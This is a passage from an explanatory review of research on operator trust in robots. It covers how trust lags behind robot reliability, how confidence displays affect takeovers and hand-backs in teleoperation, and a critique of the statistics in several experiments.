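In a simplified example with eight trust questions, trust starts at 0, rises by one when the operator reports an increase, and falls by one when they report a decrease. The sum of the eight values represents the area.

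| Question | Robot | Operator A's trust | Operator B's trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reliable | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | Reliable | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | Failing | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | Failing | −2 | −1 |
| 5 | Failing | −2 | 0 |
| 6 | Reliable | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | Reliable | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Reliable | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | −6 | −6 |

Operator A loses trust when the robot starts to fail and regains it after the robot recovers. Operator B loses trust while the robot is working well and regains it during the failure. Both have a total of −6. An indicator that made operators behave like A instead of B would do what its designers wanted, but the area would show no difference in trust.

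Whether this happened in the slalom is an open question. Answering it would require comparing when each group's trust changed with when the robot failed. Operators were asked about their trust only every 25 seconds, so the comparison could show a long mismatch like operator B's but not a delay of a few seconds.

### Should the robot show its confidence only when it is failing?

In the slides, Yanco draws a practical conclusion from the experiment: "Provide feedback only when robot is failing, not when it is working properly". The chapter's broader guideline is that designers should show operators only information essential to what they are doing at that moment, because all feedback takes them some effort.

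The experiment didn't test this advice. It compared an indicator with no indicator, and neither group had a display that appeared only during failures. The advice is inferred from the increase in workload, and whether that inference is sound depends on what caused the increase.

The researchers suspect that operators' workload rose because they had more information to process and changed modes more often. Hiding the display while the robot is reliable should help a lot if reading it was the main burden, because the robot was reliable for most of every run. It would help much less if switching was the main burden, because the useful switches happen around failures, when the display would still appear. Workload questionnaires after each run can't separate the two causes, because they give one set of ratings for the whole run.

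Some of the extra switching may also have been unnecessary. The indicator had a medium level, and operators who took over every time it dropped from the top level to medium would have done a lot of extra work for little benefit. If operators did this, showing the indicator only when confidence was low could reduce their workload. The chapter doesn't break the switches down by confidence level.

According to the chapter, the right kind of feedback depends on the effect the designer wants. A confidence level can be expected to change control allocation temporarily, while an explanation of what usually lowers the robot's confidence might permanently change how operators use the robot. Designers could then put the explanation in the training and keep the screen simpler, though the experiment didn't compare the two kinds of feedback. *Feedback Methods in HRI* (Agrawal and Yanco, 2018), a two-page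 conference paper, later returned to how feedback methods affect real-time trust and workload.

Hiding the display during reliable periods could also make hand-backs harder, because an operator who has taken over needs to know when the robot has recovered. A continuous indicator shows recovery as a rising level. A display that appears only during failures signals recovery only by disappearing, which is easy to miss while steering between boxes, and a brief message at the start of a failure gives no sign of recovery. A designer could keep the indicator visible after a takeover and hide it only while the robot is driving well. This would save effort in autonomous mode and still help the operator decide when to hand control back.

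## How far does trust lag behind reliability?

Operators in the slalom experiment reported every 25 seconds whether their trust had changed. From their answers, Desai and colleagues concluded that trust has inertia, meaning it changes later or more slowly than the robot's reliability. Neither the paper's abstract nor Yanco's slides give the length of the delay in seconds, and a question every 25 seconds could have produced only a rough estimate. Most of what researchers know about the delay comes from mathematical models that express it in trials or steps, and from experiments on how people react to individual failures.

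### From answers to an area

The area under the trust curve is the sum of the operator's running trust totals after each question. Xu (2016) reports in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* that the slalom team scored answers as in the example of operators A and B, with +1 for an increase in trust, −1 for a decrease and 0 for no change.

Suppose a run has eight periods, each followed by a question about trust, and the robot performs badly in two of them. The operator reports a decrease in trust after each bad period and an increase after each good one.

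| Bad periods | Trust after each question | Final trust | Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First two | −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Fourth and fifth | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Last two | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4 | 4 | 30 |

All three runs end at 4, so a questionnaire that measured only the operator's final trust would give the same result for each. Real questionnaires also rely on memory, and people remember the beginning and end of an experience better than the middle. Desai and colleagues give this as a reason to measure trust during the run.

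*Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* (Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2017) compared ways of summarising a person's trust over a whole experience. The average area, which is the area divided by the number of questions, did this better than a questionnaire at the end. It also makes runs of different lengths comparable. In the example, the average is 0.75 for the run with the bad start and 3.75 for the run with the bad end.

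### Do early failures do more damage?

Desai and colleagues found that early drops in reliability reduced trust in a way that questionnaires after the run did not show. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) put the result more strongly in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, writing that early drops lowered real-time trust "dramatically" more than later ones. Yanco's slides support the claim with a comparison of areas.

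A smaller area after an early drop doesn't show that people are more sensitive to early failures, because the arithmetic alone could produce it. In the table, the operator loses one point in every bad period, early or late. The area is still 24 points lower when the bad periods come first, because an early loss stays in the running total for the rest of the run, while a late loss affects only the last few entries.

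A fairer test would compare how far trust falls during each bad period. In the example, it falls by two points in all three runs (from 0 to −2, from 3 to 1 and from 6 to 4). If operators in the slalom lost more trust when the robot failed early than when it failed later, they really were more sensitive at the start.

There is some separate evidence that they might have been. *A matter of consequences*, which summarises a series of studies on robot errors, reports that errors affected trust more when they came at the beginning of an interaction and had severe consequences. However, one of those studies followed only six people over three weeks.

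The area is still useful for other purposes. An operator who distrusts the robot from the second minute of a run has more time to act on that distrust than one who loses trust near the end.

### How the scoring affects inertia

The scoring can also make trust seem to change more slowly than it does. Each answer moves the total by at most one point, so an operator who has reported six increases must report six decreases to get back to zero. If that operator lost all trust after one crash, their score would still be 5 at the next question.

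The answers themselves are better evidence. If an operator keeps reporting increases after the robot has begun to fail, or decreases after it has recovered, their trust is clearly lagging, but the length of the delay is still uncertain. Suppose reliability falls, and the operator reports no change at the next question and a decrease at the one after. Reliability fell up to 25 seconds before the first of these questions, and trust fell at some point in the 25 seconds after that question, so the lag could be anything from almost nothing to almost 50 seconds.

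Letting people report changes in trust whenever they like would give more precise times. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), participants could move a trust slider at any moment while commanding a remote robot arm that sorted stowage on a simulated space station. However, a busy operator who loses trust after noticing a failure may not move the slider until they have a free hand, so the recorded lag would include the delay in reporting.

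The project's report on Grantome describes the influence of system failures on trust as direct and immediate, which seems to contradict inertia. Both can be true if trust starts to fall as soon as the robot fails but takes a while to reach its new level. Robinette found a significant loss of trust after a robot guiding people through a navigation task failed once. This shows that trust can fall quickly, but not that it reaches its new level immediately.

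### Models in which trust carries over

John Lee and Neville Moray built the first widely used models of this process in the early 1990s, for people supervising automated control systems. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, describe both versions. The 1992 model predicts trust from how well the system is performing and whether it has faults. It is autoregressive, which means that part of the current value carries over from the previous one. The 1994 model predicts how much people use automatic control:

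Automatic(t) = φ × Automatic(t − 1) + A₁ × [T(t) − SC(t)] + A₂ × bias + a(t)

T is trust in the automation and SC is self-confidence, the person's belief in their ability to do the task. The bias term is an individual's general preference for manual control, a(t) is random variation, and φ determines how strongly previous use of automation affects current use.

Use therefore has its own inertia. Suppose φ is 0.6 and an operator has used automatic control 80% of the time. If trust collapsed immediately, so that the other terms added up to zero, the operator would still use automatic control 48% of the time in the following period and 29% in the next. A late takeover therefore doesn't necessarily mean that trust was slow to fall.

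According to a review by Lewis and colleagues, trust in one of Lee and Moray's experiments reached its lowest point only after six trials with continual faults, then gradually recovered although the faults continued. The slow decline is a clear case of inertia. The recovery suggests that people were also adjusting to the faults, and Lewis and colleagues note that faults people know about in advance don't necessarily lower trust.

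Gao and Lee's 2006 model extends decision field theory, which describes a decision as a preference that builds up until it crosses a threshold. Their extension covers a series of decisions in which each one affects what the person learns next. The preference for automation is again trust minus self-confidence. Williams and colleagues give the update rule as:

new preference = (1 − s) × previous preference + s × (automation's latest capability − operator's latest capability) + noise

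The operator's capability here means how well they would do under manual control, and s is the weight of the latest evidence. The operator changes mode when the preference passes zero and crosses the threshold beyond it.

### Four steps to a takeover

A simplified version without noise or a threshold shows how this produces a delay. Let trust close a fifth of the gap between itself and the robot's reliability R at every step:

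T(next) = T + 0.2 × (R − T)

The robot has been reliable for a long time, so R and T are both 0.9. The operator's self-confidence is 0.6. Reliability then falls to 0.3.

| Steps since the fall | Reliability | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.900 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.780 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.684 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.607 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.546 | −0.054 |

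An operator who takes over when trust drops below self-confidence would do so after four steps. The last column matches what Gao and Lee's rule would give with s at 0.2, no noise and a constant self-confidence of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.1, the operator would wait until the fifth step, when the difference reaches −0.103.

The length of a step depends on how often trust is updated. If trust is updated at each turn and turns come every 12 seconds, four steps last 48 seconds. In the slalom, where the robot passed a box roughly every 25 seconds, four steps would last about 100 seconds. The delay before takeover also depends on the operator's self-confidence. An operator with a self-confidence of 0.8 takes over after one step, even though they judge the robot no faster.

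A confidence indicator can shorten the delay without speeding up trust at all. Suppose that at the moment of the fall the display correctly shows a 30% chance of success. The operator combines this figure with their general trust in the robot, giving the display a weight *w*:

expected success = *w* × 0.3 + (1 − *w*) × T

Trust is still 0.9. An operator who gives the display more than half the weight expects a success rate below 0.6 and takes over immediately. An operator who gives it a weight of 0.3 takes over after two steps, when trust is 0.684 and expected success is 0.57. That is half the delay of an operator with no display. This would fit the slalom result, in which control allocation changed but trust did not.

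The operator has to trust the display. Repeated false alarms can make people stop acting on a warning, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. In the example, false alarms would lower *w* towards zero and bring back the four-step delay. Yang and colleagues found that more transparent automation may reduce the "cry wolf" effect.

### Fitting the models to people

Williams and colleagues tested the link between trust, self-confidence and reliance with data from 340 people who played a game with automated help. Their model treats trust and self-confidence as hidden states, each either high or low, and estimates them from what people do and report. The chance that trust changes between trials depends on the current levels of trust and self-confidence, on what the automation does and on the person's performance in the previous trial.

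A model like this represents inertia as a low chance that trust will change. If trust has a one-in-four chance per trial of dropping from high to low after the automation gets worse, the drop takes four trials on average, though some people will lose trust on the first trial and others on the tenth.

In the fitted model, the difference between trust and self-confidence doesn't explain all reliance. Williams and colleagues also cite an earlier signal-detection study in which people relied on an automated system although they trusted it less than themselves. The takeover at step four is therefore a useful illustration but a poor prediction of when a particular operator will take over. An operator may stay in autonomous mode well after trust has dropped below self-confidence, for example because steering is tiring.

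*Computational Modeling of the Dynamics of Human Trust during Human-Machine Interactions* divides trust into recent experience, trust accumulated over time, and a bias from the person's expectations. In its first experiment, 581 people did a task that made their trust rise and fall several times. Separating experience from accumulated trust is attractive because the model can then describe someone who reacts to a failure immediately but still views the machine mostly favourably.

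These models describe how people behave in general. Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek instead designed one that a robot can use to estimate its supervisor's trust while it works. The supervisors in Xu's research watch a robot follow a visual boundary, such as a coastline, and occasionally take over the steering. In each short time window, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo) updates a probability distribution over the person's possible trust levels, using evidence from the interaction and the person's reports of having gained or lost trust. Xu fits the model separately to each person and reports that it predicts trust more accurately than several earlier models. Another part of the system makes the robot behave more conservatively when it appears to have lost the supervisor's trust.

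Estimating trust from interventions is harder when the screen includes a confidence indicator. An operator who takes over because the displayed confidence has dropped may still trust the robot in general as much as before, but the joystick movements look like those of someone who has lost trust in it. The model would then wrongly report a fall in trust. It would need the indicator's readings as an input to tell the two cases apart.

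### Is trust slower to return than to fall?

Even if people adjust at the same speed in both directions, trust can take more or less time to recover than it took to fall. In the worked example, suppose the operator can still observe the robot's performance after taking over. The takeover came after four steps. If reliability returns to 0.9 right after step four, trust rises from 0.546 to 0.617 in one step, and the operator hands control back. If the bad period lasts long enough for trust to fall to 0.3, recovery takes four steps. An experiment comparing the two speeds has to account for how far trust had fallen.

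Trust probably does rise and fall at different speeds. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people used an automated aid over 40 trials, and failures changed their trust more than successes did. If trust in the example closed only a tenth of the gap per step as it rose, the return from 0.3 would take seven steps. Lewis and colleagues add that people's trust recovered more slowly after large faults than after small ones.

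Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, found that perceived reliability recovered surprisingly quickly after failures. They showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet two dollars on the robot or on a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. Ratings were counted as negative for bets on the coin, so scores ranged from −5 to 5.

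The first video showed a failure, a failure followed by a success, or a success alone. Two more videos of successes came afterwards. The failures had different effects on the next bet:

| What the robot did | Average change in score |
| --- | --- |
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 |
| Froze before picking it up | −2.46 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
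| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 |

The evidence that these failures differ is weak. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.068, above the study's 0.05 threshold, and each group had only about 30 people. The thermos result is also less odd given that 42% of participants thought that video showed a success. Still, the pattern is relevant to the slalom, where the robot made a wrong turn smoothly, much as the arm smoothly picked up the wrong object. Such failures may leave trust higher than an obvious physical problem would, even if the robot is just as unreliable.

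When a success followed the failure in the same video, scores didn't differ detectably from those after a success alone. After two more successes, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3, and every group's average score was above its starting level. But people whose first video had shown only a failure still averaged 3.88, against 4.58 for everyone else.

That gap of 0.70 is statistically significant, but it isn't good evidence that people held the failure against the robot, because the first group had seen two successes by then and the others had seen three. An observer who starts with no opinion could estimate the chance of success as (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2). That estimate starts at 50%, drops to 33% after a failure and rises to 60% after two successes follow. With three successes and no failure, it would be 80%. So a person who only counts outcomes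 would show both the recovery and the remaining gap.

The bets measure perceived reliability, which is related to trust but narrower. The participants also couldn't stop the robot, so they always saw it try again, whereas an operator who has taken over may not. In the worked example, if trust changes only when the operator sees the robot drive itself, it stays at 0.546 after the takeover, however well the robot would now perform. This is below the operator's self-confidence of 0.6, so the operator never hands control back. Even if trust recovers quickly when people see the robot succeed, it can fail to recover in teleoperation because the operator doesn't see any successes.

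One possible solution is for the robot to ask for another chance. *Will you let me try once more?* compared a conventional teleoperation interface with one that used a social avatar. The hypothesis was that social cues would make trust-repair strategies, such as admitting a mistake and promising to do better, more effective. Participants saw the social interface as more capable, which could make them more willing to delegate, but the abstract does not report how soon they handed control back to the robot. A request to try again would at least give the operator a chance to gather new evidence of the robot's reliability. However, an avatar that makes an unreliable robot look capable could restore trust too early.

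Explaining what the robot is doing may prevent a loss of trust. In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people went on a virtual military mission with a robot that left the planned path. Trust fell when the robot gave no explanation but remained stable when it gave regular updates on what it was doing and why. These updates did not increase workload. The outcome, either better or worse than the original plan would have achieved, affected trust to a similar extent with and without the updates.

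A robot can change route without becoming less reliable, so people who lost trust before knowing the outcome may have been reacting to surprise rather than poor performance. Preventing that loss is helpful, but stable trust would be a mistake if the robot had left the path because its sensors were failing. A confidence indicator can therefore prompt the operator to act, while an explanation can show that there is no need to.

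### When waiting is reasonable

The operator in the worked example reacted to the robot's true reliability, but a real operator sees only whether each turn goes right or wrong. Replacing R in the rule with 1 for a correct turn and 0 for a wrong one shows why some inertia is useful.

Suppose again that trust is 0.9 and self-confidence is 0.6. If an operator closes a fifth of the gap each time, trust falls to 0.72 after one wrong turn and 0.576 after two in a row, so the operator takes over after the second. If an operator closes half the gap, trust falls to 0.45 after one wrong turn and the operator takes over at once. If the robot normally gets 90% of its turns right, the faster operator can expect to take over needlessly about once every ten turns. For the slower operator, the chance that both turns in any given pair are wrong is only 1%.

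This slowness is a disadvantage when reliability really does dip. If it falls to 30%, the faster operator has a 70% chance of taking over after the first turn, while the slower one has a 49% chance of taking over after the second. Which operator does better depends on how often dips occur and how much harm a wrong turn does. Averaging over many turns helps an operator ignore chance errors but delays the response to real changes. That makes sense when the robot's reliability rarely changes, but when it changes often, the operator keeps relying on evidence from conditions that no longer apply.

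A lag in trust is harder to justify when the operator has better evidence than the robot's last few turns. An operator who can read the label on a box and see the robot heading for the wrong side doesn't need a second mistake before trusting it less. Ignoring an indicator that has been accurate so far is also harder to justify. But if the indicator often drops for no reason, it may be sensible to wait for the robot's driving to confirm a drop.

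High stakes can also justify returning control to the robot slowly. Lewis and colleagues report that, once trust has fallen, people take longer to use automation again when the risk is high. An operator next to a stairwell might reasonably take over after one mistake and wait for several signs of recovery before letting the robot drive again, even if their estimate of its reliability is up to date. If researchers recorded only the timing of switches, this caution would look like trust inertia.

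## Do other live displays make operators switch sooner?

Operators in the slalom experiment switched modes more often with a confidence indicator, but the researchers didn't report whether they also switched sooner. Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) measured switching time in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* and found that operators responded faster when the screen summarised what the robot had detected. This is the most direct later test of switching speed, but a warning sound accompanied the display and may explain much of the improvement.

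### Three scores and a warning sound

Participants used a real four-wheeled robot to search an outdoor mock disaster site for two victims. In autonomous mode, the robot followed a planned route, but the operator could take over and steer manually at any time. One victim was hidden behind obstacles away from the route, so operators had to take over to find that victim. Each trial lasted five minutes, during which participants also worked through an endless series of the mirror-image puzzles that Chiou and colleagues had used.

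The display gave three scores between 0 and 1. One reflected signs of human activity, namely scattered personal belongings that the robot detected. The other two showed the radiation level and the noise in the robot's laser scanner. When a score rose, a warning sounded for three seconds.

Only the laser score resembles a confidence indicator. Radiation is a danger to the robot, and belongings suggest that a victim may be nearby, which gives the operator a reason to steer even if the robot is driving perfectly. The experiment therefore tested whether a live summary of the situation speeds up switching, which is a broader question than whether a confidence indicator does.

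Each participant completed one trial with the scores and one without. In the trial without them, the screen still showed the camera feed, a map, the radiation reading, the current mode and the time left. Ruan and colleagues recruited 16 people and analysed the data from 14. They excluded one person who never used the autonomous mode because she had "zero trust in any robot system" and another who didn't follow the instructions.

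| Measure | Change with the scores | p-value | Effect size (r) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to switch mode | Shorter | 0.040 | 0.570 |
| Workload | Lower | 0.007 | 0.724 |
| Trust in their own picture of the situation | Higher | 0.031 | 0.577 |
| Trust in the system | Higher, not significant | 0.080 | 0.468 |
| Victims found | More, not significant | 0.102 | 0.436 |
| Share of manual control | Not significant | 0.173 | 0.365 |
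| Number of switches | Not significant | 0.241 | 0.313 |

The effect size *r* comes from a test that ranks participants' differences by size, so it shows how consistently people were faster with the scores, not how many seconds they saved.

The p-value and effect size for switching time match a test on 13 pairs of times, not 14, so one participant presumably had no usable time in one of the trials. With so few people, one missing time can noticeably change the p-value. If that person never responded in the trial with the scores, and we count this as the largest slowdown, the p-value rises to about 0.17. If they never responded in the other trial, it falls to about 0.02.

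Ruan and colleagues ran 12 tests and didn't correct for the number, because the study was exploratory. A standard Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0042, which none of the results reached. Still, if the tests were independent and the scores had no effect on anything, three or more of the 12 p-values would fall below 0.05 only about 2% of the time. The tests weren't independent, since a person who feels less burdened may also respond faster, but it would be surprising if all three results were due to chance.

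The scores did little to improve the search itself. The test result for victims is consistent with only three participants finding a different number in the two trials, with all three finding more when they had the scores.

### What were people responding to?

Ruan and colleagues describe the time to switch as a reaction to a change in the situation, such as the robot detecting new belongings. They don't say exactly when they started timing. If they started when the robot detected the belongings, participants with the scores heard a sound at that moment, while participants without them had to look up from a puzzle and notice the belongings in the video. A simple alert to look at the screen might have worked just as well. Testing this would take a third condition with the sound but no scores.

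Some participants waited for the three-second sound to end before they switched, so a shorter signal might have produced a larger effect. Ruan and colleagues suggest making the joystick vibrate.

The training matters too, because in both conditions the researchers recommended switching to manual control when the situation changed. Participants therefore only had to notice a change and switch. They didn't have to work out whether the robot could still cope, which is the slow part of the decision in the models of trust. A false alarm would presumably have made them take over just as quickly, and the experiment didn't measure whether taking over was a good idea.

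Another weakness is that the researchers used two layouts of the site and always showed the scores in the same one. They varied the order of the trials and the direction of the route, which controls for practice but not for differences between the layouts. If belongings were easier to spot in the layout with the scores, people would have responded faster there even without them. Six participants said the layout without the scores was harder, three said the one with them was, and five saw no difference. This is only mildly reassuring, because two layouts can be equally hard overall even if changes are visible sooner in one of them. Showing the scores in one layout to half the participants and in the other layout to the rest would have solved the problem.

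Workload fell in this experiment but rose in the slalom. The sound may explain the difference, because it lets an operator work on a puzzle without checking the screen, whereas the slalom operators had to watch the indicator. Another possible reason is that the number of switches didn't clearly increase in this experiment, while the slalom researchers suspected that extra switching had added to their operators' workload. Neither experiment tested these explanations separately.

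In Ruan and colleagues' study, participants who had little trust in the system strongly favoured manual control when they saw the scores and favoured the autonomous mode when they didn't. This would make sense if people who distrust a robot still let it drive when they can't tell what is around it. According to the abstract, however, the scores encouraged people with *higher* trust to use manual control more. The study had 14 participants, which is too few to rely on either version.

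### A forecast before the task

A robot can also report a prediction of its performance in advance. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested this online with 155 people, who guided a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. Participants could switch freely between autonomous and manual control or abort the task. Driving into a crater ended the task in failure. Debris knocked the robot off course, but only in autonomous mode.

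In some tasks, a one-sentence report above the map gave the robot's confidence in reaching the goal, on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". The robot based this rating on simulated attempts at the same course, and the rating stayed the same throughout the task. For comparison, some participants received randomly chosen reports. Everyone also did tasks with no report.

Participants failed less often with accurate reports than with none, but they also aborted more, and the pay scheme gave them a reason to. Each task started with 5 points, and participants lost all 5 for failing, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for every manual move. Aborting therefore left 2 points, which was more than they would average by letting the robot drive the whole way if its chance of success was below 40%. Manual control also lost points, and 30 moves lost as many as aborting.

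Some of the avoided failures were therefore tasks that people gave up on. Giving up can be the right decision with an expensive robot, but it isn't evidence of better-timed takeovers. The effect was also smaller than reported. Conlon and colleagues give a Cramér's V (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.22, but their test statistic of 19.8 across 904 tasks gives about 0.15. The test also treats those tasks as independent, although each participant did several.

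To measure how people divided the driving, Conlon and colleagues used a score they call control proportion:

control proportion = (robot's moves − participant's moves) ÷ (robot's moves + participant's moves)

If the robot makes 24 moves and the participant makes 6, the score is (24 − 6) ÷ 30 = 0.6. Participants did more of the driving when the report was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "fair" or better. They tended to follow the report even when it was random. Since they rated their trust after sets of four tasks, they probably had too few tasks with each kind of report to discover that some reports were worthless.

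Like the percentage of time in autonomous mode, the score doesn't show whether people switched at the right moments. A forecast for the whole route couldn't help operators much with that timing, because it doesn't show where the trouble is. Conlon and colleagues acknowledge that the score assumes the robot's proficiency stays fixed, and that a forecast can quickly become outdated in a longer or more complex task.

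Accurate reports didn't significantly increase trust. The rise in the robot's capability ratings was close to significant (p = 0.06), but the rise in its reliability ratings was not (p = 0.25). The quality of the robot's driving had a much larger effect, of about one standard deviation. So people judged the robot mainly by how it drove, but used its forecast to decide who should drive. The slalom result was similar, in that control allocation changed but trust did not.

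A second paper by the same three researchers, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (2022), reports increased trust in its abstract, along with better performance and more informed choices of mode. Conlon's project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, shows that both papers come from the same 155-person study, so the second isn't a replication.

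### A forecast that changes during the mission

The team's next system updates its forecast when something unexpected happens. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), the robot simulates the trip before it sets off. During the trip, it compares its actual position with the simulated one every second. If the two differ too much, it runs new simulations from its current position and reports its new confidence to the operator.

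The researchers demonstrated this in ten live runs, with the first author as the operator. In each run, they put a cardboard box in the robot's way. The robot stopped, reassessed the task and reported "very bad confidence". The operator took manual control, drove around the box and handed control back. The robot then reassessed the task again, reported "very good confidence" and completed the route autonomously.

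These runs show that the system works, but not that it helps people switch sooner. The operator had helped design the system, and there were no runs without the reports for comparison. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir present the runs as a proof of concept and call for full studies with other users.

The most promising part is the robot's forecast at the hand-back. The robot gave it before driving any further, so the operator didn't have to risk a few metres of autonomous driving to find out whether the robot could cope. However, the forecast came only after the operator had decided when to offer control back.

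Reassessing the task was slow, taking about 46 seconds on average in the simulated tests. In the earlier example, where the robot's reliability falls at 60 s and recovers at 100 s, a reassessment that began at 60 s would produce a warning at 106 s, after the recovery. The live assessments were presumably quicker, since the robot was still predicted to finish within 100 seconds after stopping to make them. Even so, an operator who can see a box on the camera doesn't need to wait for a forecast.

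Comparing the prediction with reality takes only about three milliseconds, so it could serve as an early warning while the robot finishes its other calculations. However, it doesn't show the operator whether a mismatch will affect the task. The interface in the demonstration displayed both measures.

The researchers have since moved on to tests with other users. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a 21-person study of whether live updates help people divide their attention between a robot and other work, but reports no results yet. In *Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration*, Conlon, Sawicki and colleagues (2025) took the idea to the Mars Desert Research Station. According to the University of Colorado Boulder (2024), Sawicki commanded a six-member crew there for two weeks, and the crew had a 30-pound ground robot and wore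 spacesuits outside.

### Confidence attached to advice

*How Confidence Information Influences Trust and Reliance in Human-Robot Teams* (2022), Alexandra Wolff's master's thesis, describes an experiment in which a robot reported its confidence in its advice. Sixty-six volunteers took part in a simulated search of a damaged building. Each participant told the robot where to go. When the robot found a victim, it recommended a response, such as a first-aid kit or a medical evacuation, and the participant accepted or overruled the recommendation. An experimenter secretly controlled the robot.

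The experiment had no autonomous mode to switch out of, so it is relevant only to whether displayed confidence changes reliance. Wolff measured reliance as the share of recommendations that participants accepted, which ranged only from 0.697 to 0.724 across conditions.

The recommendations were right 70% of the time, and Wolff concludes that reliance was appropriately calibrated with or without the confidence information. But a match between average reliance and average accuracy doesn't show this, because participants could have accepted the wrong recommendations. If 14 of 20 recommendations are right, a participant who accepts only those 14 has a reliance of 0.70, but so does one who accepts all six wrong recommendations and eight of the right ones.

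The confidence levels couldn't have helped participants tell good advice from bad. They averaged 70%, but Wolff randomised them from victim to victim, so a high level was no more likely to accompany good advice than a low one. Participants also knew from their training that the robot was right about 70% of the time, so the display gave them no useful new information. Ignoring it would have been sensible, so its lack of effect on reliance is weak evidence against informative displays.

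Wolff's abstract states that trust was higher with confidence information, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.121). On the seven-point scale, it was 0.14 points in the first mission and 0.04 in the second. The averages for the three styles of message are more interesting:

| Style of message | Trust without confidence | Trust with confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graphics | 4.80 | 5.55 |
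| Text | 5.56 | 4.82 |
| Both | 5.28 | 5.38 |

Adding confidence information was associated with higher trust when the messages were graphical and with lower trust, by about the same amount, when they were text. These changes nearly cancel out, which would explain the small overall difference. Wolff hadn't planned this analysis, the groups were small, and the second mission was harder than the first, so the pattern needs testing again. If the pattern is real, it is a little worrying, because a graphic of random numbers shouldn't make anyone trust a robot more.

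### How much detail helps?

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, compared simple and detailed displays while keeping the robot's behaviour the same. Their 25 participants used a joystick to move a robot arm under shared control. The arm guessed which object the person was aiming for and helped to steer towards it. Participants did a shelving task and a more cluttered recycling task, with no display and with each of four kinds:

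- **Simple visual:** a box on the screen around the object the robot thought the person wanted.
- **Detailed visual:** boxes around all the candidates, each with a label and a confidence score.
- **Simple spoken:** the name of the object, whenever the robot's guess changed.
- **Detailed spoken:** the likeliest objects, with the robot's percentage confidence in each.

The percentages refer to the robot's guess about what the person wanted, not to its chance of grasping the object successfully, so none of these displays was a confidence indicator in the sense used for the slalom.

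All four displays increased the share of time in which the robot's guess was right and reduced how often the guess changed. Belsare and colleagues found no significant differences among them on either measure. The extra detail did not detectably help, although 25 people may be too few to reveal a small benefit.

People's preferences depended on the task. For shelving, 52% preferred the detailed visual display and 24% the simple one. In the cluttered recycling task, 48% preferred the simple one and 16% the detailed one. One participant, who had liked the numbers while shelving, said that in the recycling task they "did not even look at the labels or the numbers". Only the simple visual display significantly increased trust, and only in the recycling task, where the average rose from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7.

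A confidence indicator may still need detail, because a drop in confidence is harder to interpret than a box around the wrong object. Participants already knew which object they wanted, so a glance at the box was enough to see what was wrong and how to fix it. An operator who sees only that confidence is low has nothing to check that against, and may not know whether to take over, slow down or wait.

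The comparison of sight and sound probably applies more widely. Participants understood the robot's plan better with visual displays and trusted it more. Several found the detailed spoken messages distracting because the messages continued while they were trying to steer. Some liked the short messages because they didn't have to look away from the arm. These results suggest using a brief sound to attract attention and a screen for the details, much as Ruan and colleagues did, although Belsare and colleagues didn't test a combination.

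### Comparing the displays

| Display | Live? | Free switching? | Timing measured? | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Situation scores with a warning sound | Yes | Yes | Yes | Faster switching, lower workload |
| Forecast before a grid-world task | No | Yes | No | Fewer failures, more aborts, more manual control after poor forecasts |
| Forecast updated during the mission | Yes, after a delay | Yes, for one of the designers | No | Not tested |
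| Confidence attached to medical advice | Yes, for each victim | No | No | No clear change in trust or reliance |
| Robot arm's guess about the person's goal | Yes | No | Only the share of time the guess was right | Better agreement, fewer changes of guess |

The slalom indicator would get a "yes" in the first two columns and a "no" in the third. The direct evidence that a live display makes operators switch sooner therefore comes from one experiment, which had about 13 usable pairs of times and used a sound to signal when to look.

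The evidence is better that displays affect whether the operator or the robot drives. In both the grid-world and slalom tasks, participants could choose modes freely and adjusted their use of the autonomous mode to what the robot reported. But the grid-world participants also followed random reports, so a display can also lead operators to choose the wrong mode.

None of these experiments timed hand-backs separately. In the search for victims, the warning sounded only when a score rose, so an operator who had taken over because of laser noise had to notice the falling score while steering when the noise cleared.

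## Where does the displayed confidence come from, and how wrong can it be?

In the slalom experiment, the researchers presumably scripted the indicator's readings along with the robot's mistakes. A robot in real use has to calculate its confidence from its sensors, its motion, a simulation of the task or the software that controls it. Each method has its own errors, and most of the methods take time.

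Scripted readings are still useful for research. The experimenter decides when the reading drops, so a late takeover can't be caused by a slow or mistaken calculation. Researchers can also script errors, for example by making one in three drops false, and see how people respond. But a perfectly timed script shows only how much a display could help at best, because on a deployed robot the reading would sometimes drop late, drop for no reason or fail to drop at all.

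### Robot vitals

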